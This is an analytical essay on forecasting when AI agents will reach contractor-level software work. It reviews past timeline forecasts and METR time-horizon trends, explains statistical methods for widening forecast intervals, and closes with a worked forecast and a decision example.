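Pimpale and colleagues also predicted 54% for agents with a simple scaffold. We can't check this prediction against public leaderboards because they favour highly tuned agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 33% with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

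Respondents to the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey made much the same error. They predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, seven points above the actual score, but underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Revenue is arguably a better guide to what clients will accept than a benchmark score is, although it includes subscriptions unrelated to contract work.

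### The AI 2027 authors' dates

The AI Futures Project, which is led by Daniel Kokotajlo and published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, has revised its dates several times. The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates at each stage. The milestone also changed, from coding to research. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers.

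| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | After 2027 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Around the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

None of these milestones has arrived, so nobody can score the forecast dates yet. Lifland's median moved later by about two years and then earlier by about five, even though the last milestone is harder than the automated coder. These medians have mostly shifted with the latest news, but all of them are within the 80% interval he gave in April 2025, which ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

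In December 2025, Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, as The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported. Lifland and Kokotajlo then graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. SWE-bench Verified was among the furthest behind, with a best score of 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had more data and had raised the overall figure to about 75%.

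*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the forecasters had cut their estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to four (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Their original estimate, in April 2025, was 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to nine. The actual rate has stayed within that interval throughout, and raising the estimate to 5.5 months took the forecasters further from the actual rate.

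The clearest error was underestimating how much AI would speed up its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's study of Anthropic to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi.

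The size of these misses depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. If the overall speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.2, which is within Greenblatt's range. The new date of 2027 is also uncertain because it is based largely on the same study.

### A good growth rate and a doubtful meaning

A forecast of contractor-level agents can fail because benchmark results improve at a different rate than expected, or because a given result means less or more than the forecaster assumed. The AI 2027 forecast did well on the rate of improvement. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, METR's 80% horizon has risen at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model. The figure is only 0.66 when compared with the graph the group originally published, but that graph contained an error and didn't show a real run of the model.

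The same forecast looks much less accurate for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the real tasks agents can do are less than a hundredth as long as the original scenario estimated. Part of that gap arises because one figure measures task length by the hours an outsider would need and the other by an insider's hours.

The forecasters had also allowed for such a gap. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of about six months on real work. Because METR's tasks are cleaner and its human times are longer, he set the threshold at ten years on METR's scale, 20 times as high. Under his assumptions, an agent with a horizon of several months on METR's tasks would still be well short of a superhuman coder.

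Some of the later revisions also changed what a given horizon was taken to mean. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at his doubling time, without any change in the trend. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

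Cotra raised a related problem in March. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually isn't, so many long projects may be bundles of shorter tasks. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing up the work and keeping good records. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. But to the extent that it does work, a threshold of 167 hours is too high, and a forecaster who got the growth rate right could still predict too late a date.

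### Does the recent trend deserve more trust?

On METR's scale, the recent trend clearly predicted results from March 2025 onwards better than the long-run trend did. But the latest year is not always the best guide. Greenblatt put the doubling time for 2024 alone at 185 days. Extending that rate from o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 gives two and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.5, less than half of what METR measured. The fit to 2024 and early 2025 was much closer, though it differed only in using a few more months of data and a different way of estimating the rate.

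Forecasts that assumed a further speed-up could also be wrong. Early in 2025, Greenblatt saw fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, which might have brought the 50% horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of little more than two hours. The first model with a published estimate above eight hours was Opus 4.6, six months later.

These forecasts also have too much in common to count as separate tests. They cover the same 20 months and mostly the same few models, and METR measured all the time horizons. Lifland and Jurkovic took their doubling time from METR's 2025 paper, and Cotra and Jurkovic now work at METR.

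The forecasts mainly tested whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last through 2026. It did, so all the forecasts that extended it did well. If growth had slowed to one doubling every seven months after Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-6 Astra would have had a horizon of about 14 hours. On a log scale, that is closer to the long-run forecast of 6.6 hours than to the recent trend's 40, so the long-run method would now have the better record.

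## How should a forecaster widen the interval?

The interval from a straight-line fit covers only the scatter of models around one line. It leaves out lasting surprises, changes in the growth rate, other curve shapes and sudden breaks. Forecasters have a method for adding each. Using all of these methods on the December 2026 data widens the forecast for contractor-level agents from a three-month range to one that runs from the present to 2030.

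### Letting surprises accumulate

A regression treats a model that lands above the line as a one-off, and expects the next model back on the line. Technical gains often last, because developers keep a better method once they have it. A random walk with drift describes this case. Each step adds an average change μ and a random shock, and later steps build on the result:

y(next) = y(now) + μ + shock

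Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied this model to the logarithms of technology costs. They estimated μ as the average of the last m changes and extended it τ steps ahead. Such a forecast has two errors. The future shocks add up, which contributes K² × τ to the error variance, where K is the standard deviation of one shock. The estimate of μ is also off, with variance K²/m, and the forecast multiplies that mistake by τ. Together:

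error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Uncertainty about the growth rate contributes τ/(τ + m) of the variance, and future shocks contribute the rest. The two terms are equal when τ = m, and beyond that distance the growth rate is the larger source of variance. The table compares the typical error for a one-year record and a six-year record, in multiples of one year's shock.

| Distance ahead | Typical error, one-year record | Share from growth rate | Typical error, six-year record | Share from growth rate |
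|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 50% | 1.1 | 14% |
| 2 years | 2.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 25% |
| 3 years | 3.5 | 75% | 2.1 | 33% |

The forecaster must also estimate K, which adds more error when the record is short. Estimating K multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of changes. This factor is two for five changes, three for four and infinite for three. The five METR models from 2025 give four changes, the fewest for which the formula works.

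Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. From each past date, they used only the preceding six years of costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with how far ahead they forecast, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts.

Their reason for widening the interval is that shocks tend to come in runs, with a good year following a good year. Allowing for this roughly doubles the variance of long-range forecast errors, which makes the intervals about 1.4 times as wide. The correction is partly a fudge factor, because the strength of the runs that best matched the forecast errors was 0.63 on their scale, while the individual cost series averaged only about 0.25.

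Their results are also evidence against using only the latest data. Forecast errors kept falling as they lengthened the record from four years to 16, even though some of the technologies had gone through breaks. But they included only technologies that had clearly improved over the full record, and nobody could have known at the start which ones those would be.

The formula works poorly on a one-year series of time horizons. After subtracting average growth, the four changes between the 2025 models are +0.56, −0.58, +0.40 and −0.38 doublings. Measurement error produces this kind of zigzag, because a score that is too high makes the next change look too small. The random walk treats each deviation as a lasting shock, so its 95% interval for the growth rate includes zero. A forecaster can rely on the formula for how errors grow as the forecast reaches further ahead, but shouldn't estimate the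 size of the shocks from so few noisy points.

### Borrowing from the longer record

Instead of choosing between the recent growth rate and the long-run one, a forecaster can average them, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. Statisticians call this precision weighting, or shrinkage. The weight on the recent rate is

w = (s_L² + ω²) / (s_L² + ω² + s_R²)

where s_R and s_L are the standard errors of the recent and long-run slopes, and ω is how much the true growth rate typically varies from one period to another. The combined slope has a standard error of √w × s_R.

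METR's latest doubling time of 110 days is a slope of 0.0091 doublings a day. If the 95% margin on that slope is 0.0046, as it is for the five-model line, the standard error is about 0.0023. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days over the long record, which is a slope of 0.0048 doublings a day, and their interval implies a standard error of about 0.0005.

| Variation between periods, ω (doublings a day) | Weight on recent rate | Combined doubling time | 80% range |
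|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6.6 months | 5.9 to 7.5 months |
| 0.0015 | 31% | 5.3 months | 4.2 to 7.3 months |
| 0.003 | 63% | 4.4 months | 3.3 to 6.4 months |

The textbook calculation in the first row would have failed because it assumes that one growth rate has held since 2019. Under that assumption, the long record outweighs the recent one, and the range excludes the doubling time of three and a half months seen since early 2025. Precision weighting is reliable only if the assumption about ω is sound.

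There is little data for choosing it. Greenblatt's doubling times for 2024 and 2025 and METR's latest one imply slopes that differ from the long-run slope by 0.0006, 0.0026 and 0.0043. The typical difference is 0.0029, which supports the last row of the table. Three values that partly reflect measurement error aren't enough to settle the choice, but the resulting 4.4 months is close to the 129 days (4.2 months) that Malo and colleagues found for models since 2023.

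The formula assumes that the recent rate and the estimate combined with it are independent. METR's January estimate for models since 2023 and the one by Malo and colleagues both include many of the recent models, so using either would count those models twice, even though it might look like a better match for the recent rate than an estimate from a series that starts in 2019.

Other technologies are a poor guide to the growth rate. The fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months, while METR's horizon has recently doubled almost three times as fast. But the data suggest that rapid progress is erratic, because technologies that improved faster also had larger yearly shocks. For a typical technology, as for DNA sequencing, the shock was about as large as the yearly improvement.

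### Weighting several shapes

When several curves fit the data about equally well, choosing one of them leaves out the possibility that another is right. The alternative is to give each curve a weight and average their probabilities:

P(crossed by date t) = w₁ × P₁(t) + w₂ × P₂(t) + …

The variance of the combined date is the average variance within the curves plus the variance between their central dates. The curves in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* illustrate this, although newer models have made their dates outdated. For a one-month horizon, the central dates of the straight line, the power law and the quadratic span ten months. The straight line alone has a standard deviation of 3.6 months. Weighting the three curves equally raises it to 6.3 months, and differences between their central dates account for almost half of the resulting variance.

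The forecaster should average probabilities, not dates. Moss's S-curve almost never reaches one month, so it usually has no date to average. With a 10% weight, it adds almost 10 percentage points to the probability that the crossing never happens.

If a forecaster weights the curves by fit, small differences in fit can produce extreme weights. One common rule makes each curve's weight proportional to e raised to its predictive score, which would turn the six-point spread between Moss's curves into odds of 400 to one. In his own illustration, Moss instead uses judgement and splits the weight equally between the two curves that bend upward.

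Averaging models also can't help when they all err in the same direction. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared extrapolation over time with experience curves, which relate costs to cumulative production. The experience curves did only slightly better, and when one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. Forecasting from a causal driver such as compute instead of time may therefore add less independent information than it seems to.

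### A chance of a break, and trends that fade

A smooth curve can't represent a sudden change in pace. The simplest remedy is a fixed yearly probability h that the trend breaks. The chance of no break in t years is then

(1 − h)^t

If h, the chance that the current trend breaks in a given year, is 20%, the trend has a 64% chance of lasting two years and a 41% chance of lasting four. In a simulation, each run draws a date for the break and then a new growth rate to use after it.

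METR's series can't determine h because it has only one widely accepted break, in 2024, in the almost eight years since GPT-2. One break is compatible with a yearly probability h of anywhere from under 1% to about 50%. Counting the faster progress at Anthropic since late 2025 as another break would suggest about one every four years, so 20% is a reasonable guess.

A forecaster should also allow for breaks in both directions, because it is unclear whether the next one will speed growth up or slow it down. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. The evidence from Anthropic supports the opposite view, though METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks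 changed several times during the study, according to Infobae, and further automation of research could make its estimate of the speed-up too low.

Forecasters who expect growth to fade gradually can use a damped trend, a method that Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie introduced in 1985. Each month's growth is a fixed fraction φ of the previous month's, so with an initial doubling time of D months, the gain after n months is

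(φ + φ² + … + φⁿ) / D doublings

With φ at 0.97, the growth rate falls by about 31% a year. If the horizon starts at GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours and initially doubles every 3.6 months, this slowdown lengthens the wait for 167 hours only from 7.4 months to 8.6. For a threshold ten times as high, the wait increases from 19 months to 30. The horizon can never grow by more than nine doublings, which would take it to about ten work-years.

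Damping protects against extending a fast trend too far, but it can only delay the predicted crossing. Results after March 2025 were above METR's long-run trend, so damping that trend would have put a forecast made then even further below them. Evidence from other technologies only weakly supports damping, since Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead and slightly slower progress than predicted beyond that. Damping is therefore better as one of several weighted curve shapes than as the default.

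### Rescaling by past errors

All these methods depend on assumptions, which a backtest checks together. The forecaster repeats the whole procedure from earlier dates, using only the data available then, and divides each forecast's error by the standard error the procedure gave. If the intervals are the right width, about 80% of the scaled errors fall between −1.28 and +1.28. If 80% of them fall between −1.8 and +1.8 instead, the intervals need to be 1.4 times as wide.

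The errors used to widen the interval have to come from forecasts, not from the residuals of the fit, because a fitted line lies closer to the points used to fit it than to new ones. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which intervals built from residuals were too narrow.

In a backtest of METR's long-run trend, the horizon grew by about 0.0094 doublings a day from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra, almost ten standard errors above the 2025 estimate. The 95% interval for the growth rate would have had to be about five times as wide to include it. Allowing the growth rate to vary between periods with a standard deviation ω of 0.003 doublings a day reduces the miss to 1.5 standard errors. But that value of ω came partly from the same growth, so the smaller miss is not an independent test.

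Backtesting a young series is weak because it gives very few separate errors. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Until more forecasts resolve, the 1.4 from other technologies is a sensible minimum.

Asking experts for a range doesn't avoid the problem. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. They also found that some experts' ranges for solar costs looked narrow compared with their own, but the two sets of ranges covered different costs, and another group's estimates broadly agreed with Farmer and Lafond's.

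Expert forecasts about AI have shifted by more than a careful interval should allow. Sarma and colleagues describe two large surveys taken a year apart. The median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier in the second survey than in the first. Changing only the wording of the question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

### One forecast from start to finish

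The forecast starts from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon in mid-September 2026. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches the 167-hour threshold 7.4 months later, in late April 2027. If the only uncertainty is the scatter of the 2025 models around their trend line, the 80% interval runs from March to June 2027.

The forecaster then adds the following, treating each range as an 80% interval on a log scale:

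1. **Current horizon.** It could be wrong by a factor of two either way. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move horizons by slightly more than that.
2. **Threshold.** The tests of contractor level discussed earlier correspond to horizons of 40 to 3,600 hours. A median of 400 hours with a factor of ten either way covers them all.
3. **Growth rate.** The combined estimate gives a doubling time of 4.4 months, with a range of 3.3 to 6.4.
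4. **Shape.** Growth is steady with a probability of 50%. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last with a probability of 30%, and 10% more with a probability of 20%.
5. **Break.** The yearly chance is 20%. A break doubles the pace with a probability of 40%, halves it with a probability of 40% and stops growth with a probability of 20%.

The next table gives the effect of each source on its own. Where the effect depends on the distance to the threshold, the calculation uses a threshold of 400 hours, which is 3.3 doublings away.

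| Source | Size of change | Months at a 3.6-month doubling time | Months at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter around the line | 0.4 doublings | ±1.4 | ±2.8 |
| Current horizon | Factor of 2 | ±3.6 | ±7 |
| Threshold | Factor of 10 | ±12 | ±23 |
| Growth rate | 32% faster or slower | −2.9 or +5.6 | −5.6 or +10.8 |
| Shape | Each doubling 10% shorter or longer | −1.3 or +1.5 | −2.6 or +2.8 |
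| Break after six months | Pace doubles or halves | −3 or +6 | −9 or +17 |

The months of uncertainty from each source don't simply add up, because independent errors partly cancel. Today's horizon has a half-width of 1 doubling and the threshold has a half-width of 3.32, so the combined half-width is √(1² + 3.32²) = 3.47 doublings, compared with a plain sum of 4.32. When the threshold is this uncertain, measuring today's horizon more accurately hardly narrows the forecast.

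For steady growth, the first three additions need no simulation. Dividing the half-width of 3.47 doublings by 1.28 gives a standard deviation of 2.71. Growth is 0.228 doublings a month, with a standard deviation of 0.057. The probability that agents have reached the threshold t months after mid-September 2026 is then approximately

Φ( (0.228 × t − 3.32) / √(2.71² + (0.057 × t)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding the shapes and the break requires averaging over many possible paths, which a short program can do by drawing each unknown at random several thousand times. The table shows the results as the sources accumulate.

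| Uncertainty included | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Reached by end of 2026 | Not reached by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter only | March 2027 | April 2027 | June 2027 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Current horizon | January 2027 | April 2027 | August 2027 | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| Threshold | Already reached | September 2027 | September 2028 | 19% | Under 0.1% |
| Growth rate | Already reached | December 2027 | June 2029 | 18% | 2% |
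| Shape | Already reached | November 2027 | June 2029 | 18% | 2% |
| Break | Already reached | November 2027 | April 2030 | 18% | 8% |

In the final forecast, the median date for agents reaching contractor level is November 2027, and the 90th percentile is April 2030. The chance that they reach it by the end of 2028 is 80%. The chance that they have not reached it falls only from 8% at the end of 2030 to about 5% at the end of 2035, because growth stops for good on most of the remaining paths.

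About a sixth of the draws come out as "already reached" because GPT-6 Astra roughly meets the lowest of the tests, an 80% horizon of one working day. A forecaster who thinks that test might be the right one has to give some probability to agents having reached contractor level by now. One who is certain that no current agent qualifies should discard those draws and rescale the rest. The 10th percentile is then March 2027, the median February 2028 and the 90th percentile October 2030, with a 9% chance that agents won't reach that level by the end of 2030.

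The medians moved as well as the ranges. The central threshold rose from 167 to 400 hours because most of the alternative tests are stricter than a work-month, and this added four and a half months to the forecast. Combining the recent growth rate with the long-run one added another two and a half months. Both shifts rest on evidence about which way the medians should move, since uncertainty alone would only justify wider ranges.

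The curve's shape makes little difference here because the threshold is only a few doublings away, which gives the curves little time to separate. Breaks have a larger effect on the late end, pushing it back by ten months. Applying the 1.4 from Farmer and Lafond's backtests to the growth rate, before adding shape and breaks, would push that row's late end back another four months, from June to October 2029.

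The threshold is by far the largest source of uncertainty. If everyone agreed on a 50% horizon of 167 hours, the forecast with an uncertain horizon and growth rate would run only from late January 2027 to early January 2028. The quickest way to narrow a forecast of contractor-level agents is therefore to agree on an acceptance test and measure agents on it directly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out that even a constant hundredfold gap between benchmarks and real work would be only about seven doublings. At the fast rate, that would take two years.

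The percentages depend on the forecaster's judgements, especially about the threshold and breaks in the trend. If the forecaster publishes these inputs along with the date, a reader who thinks breaks are twice as likely, or that they mostly slow progress, can change the inputs and rerun the calculation.

### Are wide intervals useless?

A range from "already" to 2030 can still guide decisions, because many decisions depend on the probability that agents reach contractor level early, not on the central date. Suppose a precaution costs C, must be in place before agents reach that level, and would prevent a loss of L. If work on it starts later, agents may reach that level before it is ready. Starting now is worthwhile if the probability of that is greater than C/L.

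The full forecast has almost the same median as a simpler one that uses a seven-month doubling time, a 167-hour threshold and scatter as its only source of uncertainty. The simpler forecast has a median of late November 2027 and an 80% range from September 2027 to February 2028. Suppose a company has to decide now whether to redesign how it checks software from contractors, which would take until mid-June 2027. The loss from being unprepared is ten times the cost of the work, so the company should go ahead if the chance that agents cross the threshold by then is above 10%.

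Under the narrow forecast, that chance is below 1%, so the company waits. Under the full forecast, it is 20%, even after excluding the draws in which agents have already reached the level, so the company starts work. The company would have made the same decision from either forecast's median.

A forecaster has to widen the interval in both directions, because the current horizon may be higher or lower than METR's estimate, clients may accept less than the forecaster expects, and a break may speed growth up. Extending only the late end in effect moves the median later, which requires evidence that the original date was too early. In the table, adding uncertainty about the horizon left the median in April 2027 but raised the chance of a crossing by the end of 2026 from under 0.1% to 8%.

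Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts much as defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for plausible events that would have serious consequences, without first agreeing on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues think workforce policy can respond to changes in the labour market as they appear, and that investment in innovation should continue whatever the timeline. Safety and security measures should follow changes in what AI systems can do. Those that take a long time to put in place depend most on the early tail of the forecast.

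The late tail of the forecast also matters. Zvi, writing about AI systems more advanced than contractor-level agents, argues that a plan is bad if it would take too long to carry out should they arrive in 2027, or if it fails should they not arrive that year. A company that hires contractors could therefore start preparing now to check agents' work, while keeping enough skilled people to carry on if progress stalls.

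A wide forecast is also easier to revise sensibly if the forecaster decides in advance what would change it. Sarma and colleagues suggest several triggers, including AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. If agents did this on real briefs, the forecaster would be much less uncertain about the threshold, whereas another record on METR's tasks would mainly change the estimates of the current horizon and the growth rate.
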